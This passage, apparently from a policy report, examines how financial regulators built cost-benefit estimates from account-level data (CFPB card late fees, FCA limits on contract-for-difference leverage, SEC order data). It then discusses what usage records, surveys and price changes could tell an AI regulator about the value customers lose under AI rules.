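The margin by which the $8 fee covers costs depends on the averaging method. The bureau calculated the ratio of fee income to later costs for each portfolio, then averaged the ratios, weighting them by number of accounts. Its published monthly totals allow a simpler calculation, which divides total fee income by total later costs. For August 2021 to March 2022, this gives ratios of 4.1 to 5.0, compared with 5.0 to 6.1 under the bureau's method. At a ratio of 4.1, the average fee needed to cover costs is about $7.60, so the $8 fee still covers them by about 40 cents.

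Banks objected more to the cost figure itself. Trade groups told the bureau that some banks include computer systems and buildings in the collection-cost line and others don't, because it hardly matters for a stress test which line a cost appears in. They offered their own figure of $46.30 per account for accounts at least 60 days late, but none for late payments in general. The bureau replied that the line's definition nearly matched the one in its rule, and that an issuer with unusually high costs could still use them to justify a higher fee. Still, the trade groups had a point, because a regulator that uses a dataset built for another purpose has to rely on definitions written for that purpose.

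### What needed the account rows

The ratio came entirely from totals, so the bureau could have set its $8 fee without the account-level records, which it needed for other questions.

| Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| Do late fees bring in more than collection costs? | Portfolio totals, plus the commission records from six issuers |
| Does a lower fee make people pay late more often? | Account rows that follow the same account for months |
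| Who pays late fees repeatedly? | Account rows with credit scores |
| How much does one person pay across several cards? | Nothing in the Y-14M |

To test whether late fees deter late payment, the bureau used a feature of the old rule. A customer who paid late faced a fee of up to $41 for being late again in the next six months, and in the seventh month the fee dropped back. If fees deter lateness, late payments should jump in month seven. The bureau found no such jump in a random subsample of account records from 2019. It could not have run this test with aggregate totals, because customers reached their seventh month at different times.

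This test is clever but narrow. It covers a drop from roughly $41 to $30, which is much smaller than a drop to $8. Many cardholders also probably don't know the fee schedule, so they wouldn't respond to the smaller drop, but they might respond to a widely advertised $8 fee.

The CFPB's *Credit card late fees* (2022) had earlier used the account-level records to study who pays late fees. It found that cardholders with low credit scores were far more likely than others to pay several in a year, and that the burden fell disproportionately on low-income and majority-Black neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood finding is based on where people live, which is a rough guide to a cardholder's own income or race.

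The Y-14M contains no names, and it does not link accounts that belong to the same person, even at the same bank. Someone who pays late on three cards appears in the data as three customers. This protects cardholders, but it prevented the bureau from seeing whether a person had missed one payment to make another.

The rule never took effect. Banking groups sued, and in May 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked it days before it was due to start. He first objected to how the bureau was funded, but the Supreme Court upheld the funding within a week. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), whose publisher was one of the plaintiffs, reports that he kept the block in place in December because the rule "clearly violates the CARD Act", the 2009 law on card fees. The bureau's leadership then changed. Goodwin's *CFPB Agrees to Eliminate $8 Cap on Credit Card Late Fees* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the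 bureau agreed with the banks that its cap was unlawful because it stopped issuers from charging penalty fees proportional to violations. The judge vacated the rule the next day.

So no court decided whether the ratio was right. The parties disputed whether a penalty may do more than cover the issuer's costs, and cost data could not have settled that question. An AI agency should check what its statute allows it to count before it designs a data request.

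### How the UK regulator valued limits on risky trading

A contract for difference is a bet on the price of a share, currency or other asset that the customer never owns. The customer deposits a small part of the asset's value. Some British firms offered leverage of 500:1, which lets a customer take a £50,000 position with £100, and a price fall of 0.2 percent wipes out the deposit. At 30:1, the price has to fall 3.3 percent to wipe it out.

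For *Enhancing conduct of business rules for firms providing contract for difference products* (2016), the Financial Conduct Authority took a random sample of client accounts from eight firms. It found that 82 percent of clients lost money and that the average result was a loss of £2,200. Industry totals could have given the average but not the share of clients who lost money, which showed that losses were widespread.

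The FCA's research also found that inexperienced clients lost less than experienced ones because they traded less. This didn't fit well with the FCA's proposal to set tighter limits for inexperienced clients. The FCA also didn't know how many clients were in each group. It considered the firms' own tests of customers too unreliable to use, so it estimated that at least 40 percent were inexperienced. It also assumed that half of the 1,050,000 accounts were active.

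In August 2018 the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, imposed temporary limits on leverage of between 30:1 and 2:1, depending on the asset. The FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients and a discussion* (CP18/38, 2018) proposed making them permanent in Britain. ESMA's limits would have lapsed without renewal, so the FCA used a market without them as its baseline.

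The FCA then needed to know how customers would behave under lower leverage. On 21 January 2015, one British firm had voluntarily lowered its leverage limits on a wide range of products. The FCA had trading data from that firm and from four others that had not changed their limits on the products it used for comparison. It measured the change in trading at the first firm and subtracted the change at the other four, a method called difference-in-differences. If trading fell by 33 percent at the first firm and by 5 percent at the others (invented figures), the effect of the lower limits would be 28 percentage points, because the other 5 points presumably had causes that all the firms shared.

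The calculation also allowed for fixed differences between accounts, products and weeks. In effect, it used the accounts as a panel and compared each customer before and after the change. The FCA estimated that trading fell by about 28 percent, with a range of 21 to 35 percent. Customers lost about as much as before on each pound they traded, but they lost less overall because they traded less.

Customers in the FCA's data had lost £92.5 million in the nine weeks before the change, at firms holding about 55 percent of the client money in the market. The FCA scaled this up to about £971 million for the whole market over a full year. A 21 to 35 percent fall in losses would save customers roughly £200 million to £350 million, by far the largest part of the estimated saving.

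| Yearly saving for customers | Low (£m) | High (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Trading losses avoided | 205.5 | 350.7 |
| Transaction costs saved | 53.9 | 92.0 |
| Protection from losing more than the deposit | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Risk warnings and a ban on sign-up bonuses | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 267.4 | 450.7 |

The first two rows may overlap. The FCA defined customers' net losses as losses after transaction and financing costs, then added the saved transaction costs as a separate benefit. If the £971 million follows that definition, the total counts those costs twice, and the saving should be about £213 million to £359 million.

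The nine weeks were also unusual because, six days before the firm changed its limits, Switzerland's central bank stopped holding down the franc, and the currency's sudden jump ruined many leveraged traders. The FCA estimated the fall in trading both with and without trades in francs. Its estimate of the yearly loss still seems about right, because data requested separately from 63 firms showed losses of £268.4 million in three months of 2017, equivalent to £1.07 billion a year.

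The evidence on costs was much weaker. To estimate firms' lost profits, the FCA compared stock analysts' forecasts for two companies before and after ESMA's limits began. Average forecast income fell by about £17 million a year, and scaling this to the market gave £38.5 million to £55.3 million. The FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2019) explains that these forecasts were the only public information on lost profits. The forecasts already reflected the companies' plans to cut costs and expand abroad, and both companies earned most of their income from professional traders, whom the limits did not cover. The FCA's net benefit of £229 million to £394 million subtracts a cost based on 2018 forecasts from a benefit based on an effect measured in 2015.

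Switching also distorted the figures here. Trading by ordinary customers fell by 75 percent after ESMA's leverage limits came in, but part of that fall came from customers being reclassified as "elective professionals", who could keep the higher leverage. When the FCA included their trading, the fall was 41 percent. It could calculate this because its data separated the two kinds of client.

The final rules, in the FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2019), took effect that August and September and were expected to save customers £267 million to £451 million a year. The FCA later cited the same figures as the protection its rules provide, according to Mondaq's *FCA issues warnings to consumers and investors about contracts for differences*. It was describing results with a forecast from nine weeks of trading in 2014 and 2015, although it could have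 used newer account records to find out what customers actually saved.

### One cent per hundred dollars

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has access to a far larger file, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks every order in US-listed shares and options from start to finish. In December 2022 the SEC used it to support four proposals on how the US share market works. The audit trail's cost, funding and privacy are in dispute.

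The most contested proposal concerned small investors' orders. Most US brokers send these to wholesalers, trading firms that usually fill the orders themselves instead of sending them to an exchange. The SEC wanted wholesalers to offer many of these orders in a brief auction first, so that other traders could offer a better price. It estimated that investors were missing out on 1.08 cents per $100 traded, or about $1.5 billion a year.

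The SEC picked out individual investors' orders in the audit trail and compared what wholesalers earned from filling them with what traders earned from filling orders on exchanges. It measured these earnings as the gap between the price a customer gets and the market price shortly afterwards. If a customer buys a share at $10.01 and the market price soon settles at $10.002, the wholesaler has made 0.8 cents. Small investors' orders are more profitable to fill than professionals' orders because small investors rarely know something that the market doesn't. The SEC reasoned that in an auction, competing bidders would pass some of this profit on to the investor.

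A monthly average would hide a gap of about a hundredth of one percent, so the SEC needed individual orders to find it. But those orders showed only what wholesalers had already earned. Investors would have received the $1.5 billion only if enough trading firms bid in the auctions, which had not begun, so the audit trail had no data on them.

The SEC adopted two of the four proposals in 2024, one on the statistics that brokers and trading venues publish about the prices customers get, and one on price increments and exchange fees. In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the auction proposal and a proposed standard for how brokers handle orders, and the $1.5 billion estimate was never tested in a market or in court.

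### Rules built on data that outsiders cannot see

*Government in the Dark* (August 2024) describes how SIFMA, a trade body for American brokers, banks and asset managers, tried to check the SEC's figures. In February 2023, SIFMA asked the SEC for anonymised audit-trail data under the Freedom of Information Act. The SEC put the request in a queue for complex cases and said it would not start work on it for at least three years, although it planned to finish the rules well before then. When it adopted the rule on price statistics, the SEC said it would not release anonymised subsets of the data at all.

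SIFMA's members include firms that stood to lose from the proposals, but the complaint doesn't depend on their motives. An agency may never learn of its mistakes in a dataset that outsiders can't see.

The legal argument starts with the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments. In a 1973 case about cement plants, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency can't base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. SIFMA relied on later decisions by the same court, *American Medical Association v. Reno* and *Engine Manufacturers Association v. EPA*.

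Banks, credit unions and an academic had raised the same objection with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and some of them wanted it to postpone the late fee rule until it released more data. The CFPB answered that the Fed collects the Y-14M in confidence as part of bank supervision, and that asking banks for the same data twice would have burdened them unreasonably. It cited *NRDC v. Thomas* and *Riverkeeper v. EPA* for the view that an agency may use confidential data if it discloses enough for people to comment on the method and the general data.

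The case law offers support both for and against requiring agencies to disclose the studies behind their rules. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit faulted the Federal Communications Commission for blacking out parts of staff studies on which it had relied. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote separately that the text of the Administrative Procedure Act contains no such requirement. An agency preparing a rule today should probably still plan to disclose much of its evidence, because lower courts continue to apply the older decisions requiring disclosure.

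The bureau did better than the SEC by describing its method and publishing monthly totals going back to 2016. About ten comments analysed its use of the data in detail. The totals also help readers catch other people's errors. Credit unions used them to calculate that large issuers spend $0.22 per account a year on collection and take in $13.80 in late fees, which would make the fees about 63 times the cost. The final rule repeats both numbers. But the published table gives a yearly cost of about $2.80 per account, so the $0.22 looks like a monthly cost compared with yearly fees.

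However, nobody could check the seventh-month test using only totals, and the academic commenter asked for the data behind it. SIFMA wanted a secure way for the public to examine audit-trail data and offered to help design one. An agency could let approved researchers work in a locked facility, or run outsiders' code on its own machines and return only the results. It could also pay an independent team to repeat the analysis before the comment period closes. Each option takes time and staff, so the agency has to budget for it when planning the rule.

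Publishing totals would hide individual companies' data less well in AI. The late fee table combines at least sixteen portfolios in every month, which hides any single bank fairly well. There are five to ten frontier developers, so a total would reveal much more about each one. If only two companies sell a certain kind of service, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn its rival's.

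Giving researchers access to the data carries its own risks, as the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) found. It had let outside academics use confidential trading records to study subjects such as high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. In late 2012, lawyers for CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, sent the agency a letter of complaint. It said that CME's customers were worried about data being shared outside the agency, according to a Reuters report quoted by Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-speed traders. *Restricting Access to Regulatory Data* (2013), a statement by a group of independent economists called the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, adds that CME thought outsiders might infer trading firms' strategies from the research. The law forbids the CFTC to disclose trading positions and trade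 secrets.

Besides checking the papers for confidential information, the CFTC shut down long-term research, barred the publication of finished work and removed two thirds of the economists attached to its chief economist's office, according to its inspector general, whom Zwirb quotes in *CFTC OIG Reports to Congress*. The inspector general called the allegation that prompted these steps "unsubstantiated". The CFTC is again open to working with academics, and its *Collaboration with Researchers* invites them to send in proposals.

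CME's concern about its customers' strategies may have been fair, but one letter stopped a research programme for months because the agency had no settled procedure for deciding what researchers could see and publish. An AI regulator would be even more exposed to such objections, since it would depend on a few companies for its data and for much of the expertise needed to interpret it.

### Whether the numbers are guesswork

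In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), the Harvard law professor John Coates disagreed with an assumption shared by all sides in these disputes, that a good enough dataset would yield a useful estimate. He worked through six rules, including the Volcker rule's limits on banks' trading for their own profit, international standards for bank capital, and British mortgage reforms. He concluded that precise and reliable estimates were not feasible for such rules and that agencies could only produce "guesstimates".

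Coates objected to quantifying the costs and benefits of financial rules for reasons that better data would not remove. Finance is central to the economy, so a large rule affects nearly everything, and estimates of its value depend on disputed models of the whole economy. People in financial firms look for ways around rules. Their behaviour also changes over the years, so an effect measured in one period may not hold in the next. Coates did not object to agencies thinking through costs and benefits in words, but he feared that numbers would disguise choices officials had made on other grounds, and that judges would strike down sensible rules that lacked numbers.

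The economist John Cochrane, a critic of much financial regulation, raised similar doubts from a different political position. In *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2014), he pointed out that a rule's largest effects come from how the whole financial system adapts to it, and that economists don't agree on what causes crises. A careful count of compliance hours can miss most of the important effects, such as a competitor that never opens because of the rule.

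Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, replied to the critics in 2015, arguing that an agency that refuses to quantify still weighs costs against benefits, but in a way nobody can inspect. Estimates for environmental rules also began as rough guesses, they said, and improved because agencies had to keep making them. Finance should be easier in one respect, because so many of its effects are already in money. For rules meant to prevent financial crises, they had earlier suggested that regulators agree on a standard cost of a crisis, much as safety agencies use a standard value for a life saved.

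The contracts-for-difference analysis is good evidence for Posner and Weyl's position because the rule was narrow, a firm had already tried something similar, and the gains and losses were in pounds. The estimate has flaws, but an outsider can find them and work out how much they matter, which would be impossible with a rating of "high". The SEC's auction estimate is closer to what Coates described. It began with an excellent measurement, but the estimated benefit depended on how an entire market would reorganize.

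AI rules probably divide in the same way. An analyst could make a reasonable estimate of what a thirty-day delay or a new refusal policy costs customers. The same methods would fail for a licensing system that changed which companies exist, however many records the analyst had.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

The FCA could add up losses on trading accounts because the firm records them, in pounds, against the person who suffers them. An AI developer's records might show only that a customer paid $20 and used the model for an hour a day. If the customer wrote fraudulent emails in that hour, the loss appears in the victim's bank account. Harm from bad medical advice might appear in a hospital's files, and a disaster that hasn't happened isn't in any records.

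When trading fell by 28 percent, the FCA could count most of the fall as a benefit because it knew that customers lost money on the average trade. This was still a judgement, since some customers may enjoy the gamble and accept the losses. If use of an AI model fell by 28 percent after a new safeguard, that could mean that fraudsters had left or that chemists had lost a useful tool. An analyst could tell which only by knowing what the accounts had been doing.

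The before-and-after method should work well for estimating costs. Developers change their safeguards often and on different dates, so one company's customers can serve as the comparison group for another's. This requires records from at least two developers that define accounts and tasks the same way. AI companies have no common reporting form, and even banks, which had one with written definitions, disagreed about what counted as collection costs.

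AI regulators also have no existing file to borrow. The consumer bureau got the Y-14M because the Fed was already collecting it for stress tests. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which renewed the Y-14 reports for three years, estimates that the whole family of reports, of which the card data are only a part, takes 35 companies 774,828 hours a year. That is about 22,000 hours each, compared with the 333 hours that the Commerce Department expected its quarterly AI reports to take. A one-off sample like the FCA's, from a few firms and for one decision, would take far less work than a permanent collection on the Fed's scale.

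For some harms, an AI regulator might learn more from records outside the AI industry. Banks keep account-level records of fraud, with the date and amount of each loss. But a bank can rarely tell whether the criminal used an AI model, and a developer can rarely tell whether a suspicious customer went on to defraud anyone. Measuring how much fraud a safeguard prevents would require linking the two sets of records, and the Y-14M does not even link cards held by the same person.

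## Usage records: who uses the models, for what, and what it is worth to them

An AI regulator would have to write its own reporting form for usage records, but existing datasets already contain most of the fields it needs. *State of AI* (2026) analyses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 300 models. Each record gives the time, the model, the amount of text and technical details such as whether the customer cancelled the request, but not the content. WildChat is a public collection of chats from people who got free access to a chatbot and agreed that researchers could publish what they typed. Its records also include the country, the number of turns, moderation results and a scrambled version of the user's IP address, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). Because access was free, the collection can't be used to study prices.

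### A usable extract, field by field

The extract should have one row per account per week. Tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes, are a natural measure of volume because many business customers pay by the token.

| Field | What the row holds | Term of the analysis | Protecting privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A random code that stays the same throughout the study | Value lost: follows a customer before and after a change | New code for each study; the developer keeps the key |
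| Period | The week | Value lost: length of the delay or restriction | Drop the day and hour |
| Plan and price | Plan, list price, amount paid | Value lost: what use is worth beyond the payment | Round the amount |
| Product | Chat, coding tool, or a link to the customer's own software | Value lost: which services a rule affects | Drop if the rule covers all products |
| Model version | Each version used | Value lost, and avoided harm when matched to incidents | Keep |
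| Volume | Active days, sessions, tokens | Value lost: how much use the rule affects | Put the largest accounts in bands |
| Task category | Share of sessions in each of about twenty categories | Value lost and avoided harm | Merge rare categories; never collect the text |
| Country | Where the customer is | Value lost: separates effects at home from those abroad | Use regions, or drop |
| Business sector | Industry and size band | Value lost: who bears it | Drop for consumers; merge small sectors |
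| Refusals | Number of blocked requests, by category | Value lost and avoided harm | Send counts only |
| Switching | Share of use that moved to another version or stopped | Value lost: what customers did instead | Calculate from the other fields |

These fields hardly help with compliance cost, which comes from the developers' accounts.

Task category is the hardest field to standardise. Developers have software that sorts chats by topic without a person reading them, but each company sorts differently. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the schemes used by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. All three start from O\*NET, a standard list of the tasks in each occupation, but Anthropic groups chats by specific task and the other two use broader work activities. A regulator could have every developer's software label the same few thousand test chats and then correct for differences in the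 labels.

If the number of biology questions falls after a new safeguard, a count of refusals helps to separate blocked requests from a loss of interest. The count misses people who stop asking because they expect a refusal. It also doesn't distinguish people planning a poisoning from toxicologists, so someone would have to judge a sample of the refusals.

Such a file can identify customers even without their names. If only one Danish drug maker spends $4 million a month on AI, its country, sector and price identify it. Exact times can also reveal private habits. Requests to Claude for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m., according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), so an hourly record of one account could show when its owner lies awake. To estimate the cost of a thirty-day delay, a regulator needs only the account code, week, model version, volume and price. It also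 needs tasks and sectors if it is considering an exemption, and country if it wants to leave out effects abroad.

The regulator doesn't need data from every account. A random sample of 0.1 percent of 100 million accounts would still give it 100,000 rows a week. It should add all the very largest business accounts, because a random sample would miss most of them.

Developers already follow accounts in this way for their own purposes. In a 0.1 percent sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that after six months people sent about 50 percent more messages a day and tried twice as many kinds of task (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that its existing customers' spending had grown ninefold in a year (Inc. Russia, 2026). Both calculations required linking the same customers' records over time.

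### The $172 billion estimate

Usage records show what customers did, but not what it was worth to them. For example, a free account may be recorded at a price of zero even if its owner values it highly.

The best-known estimate of that value is $172 billion a year for US consumers in early 2026, one of the main findings in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. It comes from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, who asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one of seven amounts, from $1 to $500. The answers trace a demand curve, which gives the share of users who would keep their access at each price. The area under the curve up to $500 is the average value, $124.50 a month. The total is then:

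*$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion*

The typical user's valuation is far below that average. Half would have given up their chatbots for about $11. A minority who would turn down large sums pull the average up. Twelve percent refused $500, and because the survey can't measure how much more they would want, the calculation counts their access as worth exactly $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably call this cap conservative, but the total depends on the cap they chose. A curve of the type they used, matched to their published average and median, gives roughly $90 billion a year with a cap of $200 and $280 billion with a cap of $1,000. That curve has about 17 percent of users refusing $500, compared with 12 percent in the survey, so it may overstate how many users place a high value on access.

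The number of users is uncertain as well. The $172 billion estimate assumes that 56 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI, and it excludes anyone older. Elsewhere in its report, Stanford HAI puts US adoption at 28.3 percent. The two figures presumably count users differently, but using the lower one would reduce the estimate to about $87 billion.

The survey also has more familiar problems. Respondents didn't have to give anything up, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones. The respondents had also chosen to take online surveys. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a newer survey by the same team, which puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from more users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

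For a regulator, though, the main problem is that the survey asked respondents to imagine losing every chatbot at once. A rule that delays one developer's new model would leave them with the older model and all the rivals, and respondents already used 2.6 products each on average. The hypothetical loss of $2 per account in the thirty-day example is less than 2 percent of $124.50, but an analyst can't determine from this survey whether the real share is 2 percent, 20 percent or zero.

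A regulator could commission a survey with a better question, asking people how much they would want to be paid to use last year's model for a month. It could then hold some respondents to their answers by paying them and switching off their access to the new model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that how often people use AI predicts its value to them better than any other variable in the study. If a few thousand people answered and agreed to let the regulator see their usage, an analyst could use the relationship between usage and value to estimate how much the other account holders would lose without the new model.

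### Values from prices and from time saved

Regulators can use customers' responses to price changes to estimate value without asking hypothetical questions. Suppose a developer cuts its price from $10 to $8 per million tokens, and a customer's use rises from 100 million to 120 million tokens a month. The customer saves $200 on the original 100 million. The extra 20 million must be worth between $8 and $10 per million to her, because she buys them at $8 but did not at $10. Valuing them at the midpoint of $9 adds $20 in benefit beyond what she pays for them. The price cut is therefore worth $220 a month to her, even though the developer's income from her falls from $1,000 to $960.

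Recent prices have moved enough to try estimating what models are worth to customers from how their usage responds. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), which uses the payments company's data on business spending, puts the average price that firms paid at $0.68 per million tokens, down 41 percent from its peak in March. Some of that fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models, so an analyst would need the price of each version. Spending also dips in August when engineers go on holiday, which could be mistaken for a response to prices. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) handles timing by using the exact dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released cheaper models in 2023 and 2024. Account-level records would allow the same approach for each kind of customer.

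A price cut is still a small change. To value the whole model in the example above, an analyst would have to extend a straight line through the customer's purchases at $8 and $10 up to $20, the price at which she would buy nothing. That gives $720 a month at the lower price, but nobody has observed how much she would buy at $15. Free plans have no prices from which to make this estimate.

Measuring time saved is a third way to value use, and it suits office work best. In January 2026 Anthropic began using Claude to rate anonymised transcripts for complexity, success and purpose (Anthropic, 2026). The complexity rating includes an estimate of how long a person would need without AI (Business Data Solutions, *Anthropic Economic Index*, 2026). If a report takes an hour without AI and fifteen minutes with it, the time saved is worth $30 at $40 an hour.

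That $30 overstates the loss from delaying a new model if an older one can already help. If the older model does the report in twenty minutes, the delay loses the user only five minutes, worth $3.33. The method also assumes that the person would have written the report without AI, and it has Claude judge its own success. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot, in which outsiders saw only aggregated results, where Claude's estimates correlated with the time developers actually took. That is encouraging, but estimates can correlate well with actual times and still all be twice as long. Personal use is even harder to value because there is no wage for tasks like planning a holiday, and it makes up about 35 percent of Claude chats on weekdays and nearly half at weekends.

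### The June 2026 withdrawal as a natural experiment

None of these methods easily measures what customers lose when a model is withdrawn. The nineteen-day withdrawal of two Anthropic models could help measure this, because customers didn't choose the date. In ordinary data, people who stop using a model differ from those who continue, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the people explain any change.

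These three invented accounts, which had all been using a model before it was withdrawn, show how a panel would help. The figures are in millions of tokens a week.

| Account | Before | During | After | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38, on an older model | 41 | The older model did nearly as well |
| B | 40 | 5, on an older model | 42 | The work waited or went to a rival |
| C | 40 | 0 | 0 | The customer left for good |

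The company's total would show only a drop from 120 to 43 and a recovery to 83.

An analyst could then use the Financial Conduct Authority's difference-in-differences method, with Anthropic customers who had only used older models as the comparison group. That group may have been affected too, because customers like A would have crowded onto the older models and perhaps slowed them down for everybody else. The analyst should also compare accounts of similar age, because people who have used Claude for at least six months get better results than newcomers on the same kinds of task, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026).

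Token volume can mislead even in a good comparison. Account A may have used almost as many tokens only because the weaker model needed more attempts. A count of successful sessions would help, if the developer kept one.

To put a dollar value on this behaviour, the regulator also needs to know what customers paid for substitutes. If customer B paid $200 for a rival's plan to cover the nineteen-day gap in June, then going without would have cost B at least $200. That payment is in the rival's records, so the regulator would need records from several developers or a survey of the affected customers. It should send any survey soon, before customers forget what they did during the gap.

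The episode has limits as evidence. The White House was reportedly pressing OpenAI to limit a release at about the same time, so customers may have had fewer good alternatives than usual. Those who expected the models back had little reason to rebuild their software around a rival. Customers would probably respond very differently to a year-long ban. Ordinary outages last hours, and most people wait for service to return. New releases increase use and happen often, so an analyst could combine data from many of them.

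Anthropic probably has much of the data already, because it now samples conversations every day, but its public figures aren't enough to answer the question. Anthropic says it last updated its index on 26 June, when the two models were still off the market.

### What the companies publish

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest OpenAI figures. It uses software to sort a monthly sample of one million messages from adults on consumer plans, excluding Enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In September 2026, 28.1 percent of messages were requests for practical guidance, 21.4 percent for help with writing and 20.2 percent for information, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). Work-related messages made up 32.2 percent of the total.

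Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that help with coding made up only 4.6 percent of requests. On Claude.ai, computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of conversations in February, according to figures collected in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies have different customers, count different things and use different categories. An analyst who took 4.6 percent as coding's share of all AI use would badly underestimate what programmers might lose from a rule.

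A task's share of messages can also fall while its use grows. In France, the share of work messages about correcting documents fell from 24.4 percent in early 2025 to 17.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. According to Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026), this doesn't mean people correct fewer documents. If the number of work messages doubled over that time, the number about corrections rose by about 40 percent.

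OpenAI's own series also disagree with each other. Its 2025 study with Harvard researchers put requests for information at 24 percent of use by mid-2025. Signals gives 18.3 percent for June 2025, although both used the same instructions to classify messages. Search Engine Journal found no explanation in the release for the difference.

Researchers can't work out the reason from the public files, which contain no messages or accounts. In the first version of Signals, each row was a share or a rank for a group, such as the fraction of a month's messages about writing, and OpenAI added random noise so that nobody could learn about a particular message. This protects users well, but it also means researchers can't build a panel that follows the same users over time.

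Anthropic's June 2026 edition covers more products: chat, the agent product Cowork, Claude Code for programmers, and direct connections from customers' software. Explanations were the most common result of chat and Cowork sessions, at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent. Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions, as a valuation survey would need to do. The respondents were far from typical, since about 30 percent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent were women.

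The June figures also give reason not to use tokens as a stand-in for value. Work in better-paid occupations tends to use more tokens, but chats about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many as chats about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. In a later Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions, data analysis was the most common use, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

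### Checks from outside the companies

Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist, says of the companies' usage data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." She and Shayne Longpre lead the AI Observatory, a project to fill that gap, which Guo describes in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. It combines 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people had with 52 models between 2023 and 2025. The conversations come from seven datasets that researchers collected with users' consent.

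In August 2026 the Observatory applied one company's filter to independently collected chats, and it removed about half of them. Such a filter can skew usage figures if it removes some kinds of chats more often than others. For example, if health questions made up 10 percent of the chats it kept and 30 percent of those it removed, the published share would be 10 percent when the true share was 20. A regulator should therefore ask a developer for a count of the chats it removed and the reasons for removing them, along with the remaining data.

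Companies' reports on how people use their models can leave out some uses. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat contains plenty of erotic fiction, but that reports by OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention erotic content.

Independent collections have their own bias, because their users are volunteers. WildChat's chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI models, so its users are probably more technical than most. The Observatory's data also end in 2025, before the current models existed. These data are better for checking a company's method than for measuring use today.

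The companies could easily disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies out of 100 on what they make public. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and usage data and the models' effects on the economy were among the most opaque topics. New criteria and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but OpenAI's score dropped by 14 points and Meta's by 29. The index predates Signals, so it understates what OpenAI now publishes about use. IBM's score of 95 suggests that disclosure on this scale is possible, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and has less consumer use to report.

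### What developers' own records miss

Even complete records from every frontier developer would leave out some users and count others twice.

Business customers are the largest gap in the published figures. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company doesn't train on what these customers type by default. OpenAI publishes its figures on business use in a separate series, Enterprise Signals. A developer still needs to know what business customers bought to bill them, so a regulator could get the account, price and volume, but might not be able to get the type of task.

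Developers' usage records don't identify customers who buy through resellers. For example, Anthropic's published figures on how customers' software uses Claude cover only traffic sent directly to the company, so they omit firms that buy Claude through a cloud provider. An app maker with a million users may also appear as a single row in the records, which hides the differences between those users.

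Usage studies can omit accounts that matter for cost-benefit analysis. OpenAI's 2025 study excluded deleted and banned accounts, logged-out users, minors, and anyone who had opted out of training, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. Customers who delete their accounts after a new safeguard may be the ones it hurt most, and much of the misuse would be in banned accounts. A regulator should ask developers to keep a minimal record of each closed account, with the date and reason for closure. Developers could also count temporary chats, which ChatGPT leaves out of a user's history, towards weekly volume without storing their content.

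Developers' own use belongs in a separate category. Valued at the prices Anthropic charges customers, its internal use of Claude has exceeded its monthly staff costs since April 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026). A rule that limited internal use could be expensive even if it affected no customer accounts.

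The number of accounts can differ from the number of users, because a family may share one subscription and one person may have separate accounts for home and work. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, one user in ten had at least five AI products. If such a user moves a task to another company's service, a regulator with only the first company's records would count a loss, even though the user may have lost almost nothing.

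For models that people run on their own machines, download counts are a weak substitute for usage records, because one copy may serve a whole firm and another may never run.

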